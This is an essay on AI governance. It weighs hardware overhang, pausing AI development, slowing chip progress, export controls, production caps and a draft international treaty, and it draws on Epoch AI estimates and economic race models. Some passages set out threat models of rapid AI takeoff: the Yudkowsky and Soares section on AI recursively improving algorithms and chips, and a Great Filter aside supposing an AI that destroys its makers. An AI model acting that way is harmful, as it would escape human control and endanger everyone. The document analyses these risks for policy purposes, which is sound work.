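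Their case depends on time during the takeoff being more valuable than time before it. During the takeoff, researchers could test safety methods on very powerful models and use each generation to help make the next one safe. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause today would mean about three fewer months later, because hardware would keep improving during the pause while algorithms would not. On that estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, in which case the pause would do more harm than good.

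In the same post, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. OpenAI's plan therefore requires companies that have raced to AGI to slow down together once they get close. A commenter on the post objected that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had intensified the race and made such cooperation harder. Three Chinese developers have since come within months of the leaders. Hadshar and Lintz were right that the number of labs could grow, but ChatGPT's success probably contributed to that growth.

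### Spending that enlarges the supply

Chip companies build factories when they expect customers, so using more hardware also leads them to produce more. Epoch AI traces the present boom to ChatGPT. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and yearly investment in AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion by 2026.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI hardware and the largest training run uses 1. If developers spend cautiously, the largest run might stay at 1 while total hardware grows to 200, so the largest run could then jump 200-fold. If they spend heavily, the largest run might grow to 20 and total hardware to 1,000, so it could then jump only 50-fold. But if someone then finds a new method that needs only 10 units to build powerful AI, there is enough hardware for 20 such systems after cautious spending and 100 after heavy spending.

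Heavy spending on hardware makes progress smoother if powerful AI comes from ever larger training runs. But if it comes from a new method that needs little compute, that spending leaves a larger hardware surplus and lets more developers build powerful AI.

The argument also needs the largest runs to grow faster than the world's hardware. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
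|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Length of those runs, since 2020 | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI's hardware, in 2024 and 2025 | about 4-fold |
| World's AI hardware, in 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year and total hardware grows 2.5-fold, the possible jump halves every year and would fall from a hundredfold to tenfold in 3.3 years. But some of the growth in training compute came from longer runs, which need no extra machines. The hardware used in the largest run grew about 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate the same fall would take about six and a half years. Runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and developers would reach that limit around 2027 on current trends.

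Recent growth may have been slower. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is 2.6 times the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. The world's AI hardware grew by about the same factor over a year, so the largest run's share of that hardware may hardly have changed.

Developers do not always want a bigger training run. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. An Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI was disappointed that its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A lab that wanted to prevent an overhang would have to pay for large runs even when smaller ones produced better products.

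Labs can also move machines that are already in use to a larger training run. If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, as Denain and Wu found for 2024, and research took half of its total compute, the company could put 20 times as much compute into final runs by stopping everything else, without renting more chips.

If the leading labs kept growing faster than the industry, the room for a jump would eventually run out. Epoch AI estimates that the labs could then maintain fourfold growth only if investment in AI hardware more than doubled every year, which would require AI to speed up the whole economy. Growth in training compute would then depend on chip production, as Altman's argument requires. But the world would have far more hardware than it has today, and a more efficient new method could use all of it.

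### Objections from Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that racing ahead to avoid an overhang is suicidal. They give their reasons in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They think intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which progress becomes much faster. An AI that needed a large part of the world's hardware might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster and smarter AIs could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such improvements because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 10 million people at 100 watts each.

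The best answer is that weaker AIs would find many of these improvements first. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model in which capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. The record so far fits that model fairly well. Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A change of method therefore more than doubled the pace without any sudden increase in hardware.

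But steady progress can still be too fast. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, yet other animals had no time to adapt. Using all the world's hardware prevents a jump that depends on spare machines, but does much less to prevent one that depends on better software.

They also object that the end of training frees a large amount of hardware. Bigger runs make this worse, because each new run's hardware can usually operate more copies of the finished model than the previous run's hardware could. Developers could reduce the surplus by making each copy use more compute, for example by having many instances of a weaker model work together on one problem. Society might then encounter ten AI researchers that each use a great deal of compute in 2029, instead of ten thousand that each use much less in 2030. This is probably the best way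 to use up hardware early, but it works only if the compute-heavy version is good enough to be worth studying.

Even without thresholds, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that building smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make them safe. Developers grow AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. Altman had already answered this kind of objection, writing that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Both claims can be true, because access to a powerful model helps with experiments, but some research has to happen in sequence, and a lab cannot speed it up by training the next model sooner.

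Their last objection concerns Altman himself. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion from investors to make more AI chips. Lovely noted that even 1% of that would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the overhang argument was an excuse for racing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the chip plan destroyed the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy.

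An argument can be right even if the person making it acts against it. Someone could consistently want developers to use existing chips sooner and still oppose new factories. A factory takes four to five years to build, so Altman might also have expected AGI to arrive before the extra chips did. In that case, the chips wouldn't add to the hardware available when AGI arrived, but they would speed up the takeoff afterwards. One reader suggested that special chips could help OpenAI stay ahead of less careful rivals, but another replied that Altman seemed to want factories around the world that would supply everyone. OpenAI's growth has used up some of the existing overhang, but the demand behind that growth also encouraged chip companies to expand.

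### What could happen after a pause

The overhang argument is also a reason not to pause AI development, since capabilities might leap when the pause ended. The size of the leap would depend on what happened to the chip industry during the pause.

Suppose the largest run uses 5% of the world's AI hardware when a three-year pause begins, so a 20-fold jump is already possible. The table shows how the possible jump depends on how much hardware grows during the pause.

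| Yearly growth in hardware | Largest possible jump after three years |
|---|---|
| None | 20-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 68-fold |
| 2.5-fold | about 310-fold |

Without a pause, the largest training run would have grown 125-fold over three years at the recent rate. Developers could return to that trend immediately after a pause only if the world's supply of hardware had kept growing quickly, and a single run would then need 40% of it. The run would also cost far more than those before the pause. If price-performance kept improving at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, a fixed budget would buy only 3.3 times as much compute after three years.

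If AI companies ordered fewer chips during a pause, chipmakers would have less reason to develop better designs, and fewer people would enter the field. People would keep using existing models, though, and companies would still need chips for recommendations, video and robotics. Research and training at the five leading labs probably used only about a fifth to a quarter of the AI hardware running at the end of 2025. But many buyers order chips for the models they expect in future, so a ban that looked likely to last could reduce demand by more than that share.

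Developers would also need time to use the surplus. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, although developers could convert some existing sites sooner. If a takeoff without a pause would have lasted only a year or two, using up the surplus might take just as long, and safety researchers would lose little time with advanced models. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* expects progress to partly catch up after a temporary slowdown. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the most dangerous period before it would be shorter.

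If the ban limited only the largest training runs, research on better algorithms would continue on smaller models, and companies behind the leaders could catch up. More developers would then be ready to start large runs when the ban ended. A gentler rule could let the largest run grow slightly faster than total hardware. If the largest run grew threefold a year and hardware 2.5-fold, the possible jump in run size would halve about every four years, without a sudden release.

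### A model of how slowing down could backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives the argument a mathematical form. It treats capability as a sum of logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money spent on training, hardware efficiency is operations per dollar, and software efficiency is capability per operation. The total is the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so a tenfold increase in any of them adds 1. An explosive takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, at which point AI can do most intellectual work.

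Each of the three has a limited reserve of possible improvement. Investment, for example, can grow by four factors of ten. Before the takeoff, developers use up about 3.7% of each reserve a year. Afterwards the basic rate is a hundred times higher, with adjustments for delays such as the time it takes to build a supercomputer. The speed of the takeoff is the sum, over the three reserves, of:

initial size × share remaining × rate of use

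The takeoff always starts at 36, so if investment contributes an extra factor of ten, hardware and software together have contributed a factor of ten less by then. This leaves more of their improvements still to come, and software improvements can come fastest because thousands of AI researchers can work on them.

When developers use up the investment reserve three times as fast before the takeoff, the takeoff's maximum speed rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. The model then adds the hardware that becomes free when training ends, on the assumption that a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many AI researchers, who improve software about 3.2 times as fast. With this effect, tripling the rate of investment raises the maximum speed from 24 to 52.

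Both results come from simulations of faster spending, not of a pause. The post argues that a pause in software research would have a similar effect, since it would also leave more software improvements for the takeoff. The model therefore counts at least as strongly against Altman's policy as against a pause. By the same logic, a ban that limited spending on training but allowed software research could make the takeoff slower. The model does support early spending if AGI is so far off that investment would reach its maximum anyway. Early spending would then give people longer to study capable models without changing the speed of the takeoff.

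The figures are only illustrative, because some of the inputs are arbitrary and others were chosen to make the takeoff start around 2040. A commenter objected that the model treats the investment reserve as fixed, when it grows with AI chip production. Rapid spending would give the reserve less time to grow, so the model may underestimate the benefits of spending rapidly. This criticism is fair, but rapid spending also causes some of the growth in chip production.

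The post suggests that improving software before the takeoff could be safer than enlarging training runs, and that open-source developers could help. However, better algorithms also make powerful AI cheaper to train, so the same work could both slow the takeoff and lead many more developers to compete.

### The search for earlier overhangs

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, working for AI Impacts, looked for past cases in which something outside a technology had halted its progress, an important input had kept improving, and progress had then rapidly returned to the old trend. His main sources were a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress.

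The land speed record, his closest match, stalled because of the Second World War, which also produced the jet engine. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. The rapid gains that began in 1963 lasted only two years and did not quite bring the record back to its old trend. Record attempts also had little economic value, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine much sooner if faster cars had been worth more.

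The history of optical cable capacity looks even more like the predicted curve, but progress stalled because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time, not because anyone had banned it. This makes it weak evidence about pauses, though it resembles the older idea of an overhang, in which a missing insight holds back progress.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, gave no sign of an overhang. Americans drank less after it than before, which suggests that alcohol had not suddenly become much cheaper, although Heninger could not find good price data. People seldom expect an overhang. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, hope that lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level, but they do not expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

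Interwar navies are a disputed case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, but aircraft kept improving. The limits ended in 1936, and during the war the United States added about 27 large aircraft carriers to the seven it had at the start. One dataset shows the American navy's total tonnage growing almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger discussed the case with a naval history specialist and came to distrust these figures, which mix warships with supply ships and are sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. He also found no similar pattern in most other great powers' navies. The United States would have built many carriers in a war with Japan with or without the treaty, so the growth mainly reflects wartime spending.

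Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because bans seldom end completely. In 1974, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the work under strict guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar. Investors and skilled staff may also leave a field during a ban, and staff return slowly.

His search is a good reason not to treat a leap after a pause as the most likely outcome. It is weaker evidence about how large a leap would be if governments fully lifted a ban, since he found so few such cases. According to a comment on AI Impacts' blog, AI might be different because progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The strong link between training compute and performance supports this view. But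 a long pause in AI would also slow progress in compute, whereas racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

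## Slowing hardware progress instead

An alternative to pausing AI training is to slow hardware progress. This would reduce any overhang and keep training expensive, so fewer developers could afford it. Hardly anyone has campaigned for this, but several writers have asked whether it would make powerful AI safer and whether governments could do it.

### Bostrom's weighing

Bostrom considered the effects of hardware progress in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 discussion by the book's online reading group, lists his points. Faster hardware brings powerful AI sooner, which he thought was probably bad. Developers can also use brute force to find a system that works without understanding why it works, and he expected this to increase the danger.

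Better hardware also creates a larger overhang, and so a faster transition to very powerful AI. Bostrom saw a possible benefit in a fast transition because it makes a "singleton" more likely, meaning a single power that can settle the most important questions for the whole world. But people would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to limit the hardware an AI could reach. Small projects would also have a better chance of success, and he thought they were less likely to care about safety.

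Hardware had done some good, such as making the internet possible, but Bostrom suspected that the world already had enough of it for such purposes. He concluded that more hardware was probably bad from an "impersonal" point of view, which gives as much weight to future people as to those alive now.

His point about brute force has held up well, since labs now get much of their progress from scale and understand little about how their models work. His point about small projects is weaker, because the largest labs are racing too. The supposed benefit of a singleton is also open to dispute, since anyone who fears concentrated power, as Forethought does, would count it as another drawback of faster hardware.

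The group's organiser also summarised the views of Kenzi Amodei, who agreed that people probably shouldn't celebrate faster hardware but questioned two of Bostrom's steps. Bostrom assumed that the dangers humanity faces while waiting for AI are small compared with the danger of building it. Amodei replied with the Great Filter argument. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, and none shows any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step towards such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers. Some other danger would then be more likely to come first, and slower hardware would leave people exposed to it for longer.

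One participant answered that no known danger looks nearly deadly enough, which suggests that the hard step is in the past. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then never leave its planet. If either is right, the lack of visible alien civilizations gives little reason to hurry.

Amodei also objected to the idea that the world had enough hardware. He argued that people probably felt they had plenty of machines in the 1800s and plenty of computers in the 1960s. This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because today's language models depend on chips that nobody could buy then.

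### Sandberg's suggestion

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg suggested several precautions against a late breakthrough, the most tentative of which was slowing Moore's law. He also wanted researchers to recognise the risk, and he wanted incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology.

He doubted that any of it would happen. A late breakthrough would surprise most people almost by definition, and few would pay for years of protection against something that seemed unlikely. "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?" he asked. Finding anyone who would is harder today, because much more money depends on faster chips.

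Sandberg also considered getting powerful AI earlier, before much surplus hardware had built up. Developers could remove the software obstacles, which he thought would be very hard, or speed up brain emulation, copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks. Emulation needs an enormous amount of computation, so slowing hardware progress would delay it too.

### How developers respond to dearer compute

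If chips improved more slowly, compute would cost more than it otherwise would. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what this does to developers in a race. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, X<sub>p</sub>, and safety, X<sub>s</sub>. The performance p and safety s that it achieves are:

p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

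s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> ÷ p<sup>θ</sup>

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. β and α measure how quickly the results grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The model expresses safety as odds, so an s of 15 means that a developer avoids causing a disaster 15 times out of 16.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of all the developers' performance. If σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and d is what a disaster would cost the developer, its expected payoff is:

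σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X<sub>s</sub> + X<sub>p</sub>)

Jensen and colleagues find the equilibrium by computer. The program starts with a guess, works out each developer's best response to the others, and repeats this until no developer would gain by changing its choice. They tested their conclusions at many settings but did not prove them.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and every developer cuts its compute for each to a quarter. The cut in safety compute halves s. The cut in performance compute halves p, which multiplies s by 2<sup>θ</sup>. With both cuts, s doubles if θ is 2 and falls by about 30% if θ is 0.5.

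In equilibrium, developers don't cut both kinds of work equally, so the changes are smaller. The table gives the probability of disaster with two developers, if a disaster is as bad for each of them as winning is good and A is set so that the risk starts at 12%.

| θ | Original price for both | One developer pays four times as much | Both pay four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 13% | 15% |
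| 2 | 12% | 11% | 10% |

When θ is 2 and the higher price applies to both uses of compute, each developer buys 79% less for safety and 62% less for performance. It also spends less money on safety. The risk still falls because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. More expensive compute can therefore reduce risk without making any developer more careful.

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues mention one experiment in which models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful, but that is weak evidence about systems smarter than people. People who expect such systems to be very hard to control are in effect expecting a high θ, so under this model they should favour more expensive compute.

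The model assumes a fixed number of developers, but high prices would keep some out of the race. In most of the race models, having fewer developers is a further benefit, so this model may understate the case for slower hardware.

### Raising the price for some developers only

Governments can also make compute more expensive for some developers than for others. In the model, the effect depends heavily on who gets the lower price. Suppose one developer is better than its rival at turning compute into performance. If θ is high, a discount for the better developer does less harm than the same discount for its rival, but giving no discount is safer still. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to give the discount to the weaker one, which might otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

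Helping the more careful developer can increase the risk of disaster. If carefulness means fearing a disaster more, giving the less fearful developer a discount is often safer, because the fearful one won't compromise much on safety even when it is behind, while the other feels less pressure to cut corners once it is ahead. If carefulness means believing that safety is hard to achieve, helping the careful developer is better when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are similar, helping the careful one may make the race more dangerous.

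These results weaken the argument that export controls improve safety because American labs are more careful than Chinese ones. For that argument to hold, the controls would also have to open a large gap between the two, or the developers would have to differ greatly in how hard they think safety is.

### How few companies make the chips

The most detailed argument that governments could slow hardware progress is *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. He was mainly interested in delaying brain emulation, which some people consider dangerous. He assumes for the sake of argument that a delay would be desirable, calling this "a case I cannot make nor will make here".

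Gwern argues that chip production is open to regulation because it depends on a few very expensive factories. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, while TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, projected more than $26 billion for one it planned to start in 2015, which is a doubling about every four years. As costs rose, the number of manufacturers fell from twenty that could make chips with features of 130 nanometres to five that could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres.

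Gwern argues that even if regulation pushed production into smaller, scattered factories, these would be hopelessly uncompetitive, because chipmakers lower their costs by producing in huge volumes and learning from experience. The move would raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulator wanted. Advanced factories also use so much power and water that a government could hardly hide one.

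Moore's law had by then held for more than 60 years, but Gwern notes that nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had instead subsidised chip research, first to compete with the Soviet Union and later to help their economies. A government that wanted slower progress could start by withdrawing those subsidies.

Production is even more concentrated in 2026. *The Closing Window* reports that a few factories, most of them owned by TSMC, make virtually all high-end AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply if they agreed, but these companies are among the most valuable in their countries, so each government would have a lot to lose by restricting them.

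### Export controls

Export controls are the only one of these measures that governments already use on a large scale, and they have changed often. For example, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). A November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this. It restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

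The same department has been making some sales easier. The official in charge of export controls pressed staff to speed up approval of H200 sales to China, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A company planning its next training run will find it hard to predict what it will be able to buy.

Even strict export controls would mainly change who gets chips, because factories would keep running and buyers elsewhere would buy the chips that China could not. The controls can still reduce the number of capable developers, since three of the seven companies closest to the frontier in spring 2026 were Chinese. But those three got within months of the leaders while the controls were in force.

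Controls on chipmaking machines go further, because they limit where anyone can build new factories. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping such machines out of countries that would probably not comply with a future agreement. It also suggests that small buyers use chips through the cloud instead of owning them. That would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that governments could monitor, although it would not by itself reduce the number of developers.

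### Caps on production and on clusters

A cap on production would limit total supply. If the world's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a one-year halt in production would leave the world with 40% of the compute it would have had, and a two-year halt would leave it with 16%. As demand grew, prices would rise and small developers would be the first to drop out.

The largest owners of compute would gain from a cap on supply. In the earlier stockpiling example, growing supply and better algorithms made room for 28 developers besides the leader. With supply capped, there would be room for only eight. A cap would therefore keep out many of the competitors that a leading lab cannot afford to keep out by stockpiling. Buyers who expected a cap would also rush to get chips before it began. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might do the same before a ban, to keep some compute unmonitored.

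Governments could instead limit the size of clusters or of the training runs on them. Ordinary buyers could still get chips, and companies could still run existing models. But researchers keep finding better ways to spread a training run over many small clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or, failing that, lowering the permitted size, which would mean inspecting many more owners.

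| Instrument | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Where new chips go | World supply keeps growing |
| Export controls on chipmaking machines | Where new factories can open | Rivals have more reason to build their own machines |
| Cap on production | Total supply of new chips | Installed chips remain, and their owners gain |
| Limits on clusters | Size of unmonitored training runs | Better algorithms need smaller clusters |
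| International halt | Large training runs and some research | America and China must both accept inspections |

### An international halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that combines several of these measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

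Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size, running at 35% utilisation, would take three weeks to reach the lower threshold and almost six years to reach the upper one. The two limits therefore fit together well for anyone who has only one such cluster.

The treaty would let chip production continue, but inspectors would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. Owners could keep running today's models. Keeping chips and factories in operation makes the halt cheaper but shortens the "breakout time", the time a country would need to build dangerous AI after abandoning the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and factories could extend this to a decade or more.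 They chose the milder version as a compromise, relying on verification and members' willingness to act against violators, first with sanctions and in extreme cases by disrupting a project.

They think participation must be global. They estimate that an American halt alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

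### Hardware that already exists

A limit on new chips would not affect the 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents that are probably already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, it could complete a training run of about 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing for some time even if chip production stopped tomorrow.

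Scher and colleagues therefore reject the idea of monitoring only new chips, even though these would soon outnumber the old ones. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. These chips would be difficult to find, because smuggled chips have no reliable sales records and governments may refuse to open military data centres to a rival's inspectors.

Rival production would weaken a cap more slowly. Even if Huawei doubled its supply of fast memory every year, it would need about six years to reach Nvidia's present level. A cap without China could therefore hold back most of the world's supply for several years. But it would give China a strong reason to invest in its own chips, and Chinese labs have shown they can stay close behind the leading labs with much less compute.

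### How much better software can offset

Developers can make up for a lack of hardware with better software. The organiser of the 2015 reading group illustrated this with a set of curves for the game of Go, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that play equally well.

If algorithms improve a-fold a year and hardware would have improved h-fold, one year of better algorithms offsets this many years of halted hardware progress:

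log a ÷ log h

For a freeze in chip technology, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). For a halt in the growth of the world's compute, it uses growth of 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years of frozen price-performance offset | Years without growth in total compute offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.4 |
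| 3-fold | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 10.3 | 4.5 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. MIRI's high estimate is 60-fold, but it would be closer to 16-fold if MIRI used the median. At Epoch AI's best guess, one year of better algorithms makes up for nearly six years without progress in chip technology, or between 4.5 and 7.5 years given the uncertainty about hardware.

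Freezing chip technology also does little to slow AI progress, because most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and without better price-performance it would still have grown about 3.4-fold. If spending and algorithms kept their recent pace, a one-year freeze would delay a given capability by only about five weeks, assuming tenfold algorithmic progress a year, or eight weeks, assuming threefold.

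Prices could fall even during a freeze on hardware progress. Google's TPU v6e chips give 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times. Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, but Nvidia's customers also pay its large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, buyers would get more compute for their money without any technical progress.

### Whether software could keep improving

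The table assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without new hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that they would improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete (its time horizon) grows in proportion to the growth of research compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. If compute stops growing, progress eventually stops.

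They apply this rule to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then be able to succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. By the same rule, if only price-performance stopped improving, training compute would grow a quarter more slowly, and the time horizon would double every nine months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out AI researchers continuing to improve software on fixed hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models that possibility. In its model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but AI that outperforms top experts does research ten times as fast as AI that just automates coding. Going from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes about 18 months if compute doubles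 every six months, and about 32 months if compute is frozen from the start.

Halting compute growth completely would therefore eventually stop progress in one model and delay it by just over a year in the other. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, which nobody has tested well. A halt to hardware growth would have the most effect if it began before AI could do most AI research.

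A halt might also affect small developers differently from large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithms improved less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023 for small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. That is at most about 1.5-fold a year, so for small developers a year of better algorithms would offset only about one year of frozen chip technology. Slower chips would then keep them out much more effectively than the average figures suggest. However, Mertens and colleagues measured much faster gains for modest abilities, which is evidence against this.

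Slowing hardware progress could also change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which each new algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it, so capabilities stop improving if compute stops growing. But labs that could no longer get bigger clusters might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic researchers already do. If they succeeded, slowing hardware progress could increase the number of capable developers, which it was meant to limit.

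Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable AI, because better algorithms let smaller clusters train equally capable models. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take about seven years before a cluster of 16 H100s could train a model equivalent to Grok 4 in one year. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take about three and a half. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, since the transformer alone may have been worth two years of ordinary progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large clusters. *The Closing Window* describes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of hardware as difficult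 to reverse.

### What slower chips would cost

Slower progress in chips would affect far more than AI labs. Gwern expects it to keep the price of processing power high, which would most hurt makers of cheap devices and people in poor countries. Many businesses also assume in their plans that computing will keep getting cheaper. He adds that any delay in economic growth causes deaths, because poverty kills people.

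Limiting only AI chips would spare phones and ordinary computers, but could still delay medical research that uses AI. To reduce this loss, the draft treaty allows existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would still sacrifice some useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead. The treaty's monitoring powers could also help an authoritarian government, although they think uncontrolled development would concentrate power more.

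How much these losses matter depends partly on whose lives count. Bostrom noted that people who care only about those already alive have a reason to want faster progress, since most people alive today will die within a century unless new technology saves them. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million annual deaths worldwide. A year's delay would then result in 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of the world's population. For someone who values only present lives, and values them equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

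The organiser of the reading group argued that such people should become much more afraid of a catastrophe once society had even a modest chance of greatly extending life, because they would have many more years to lose.
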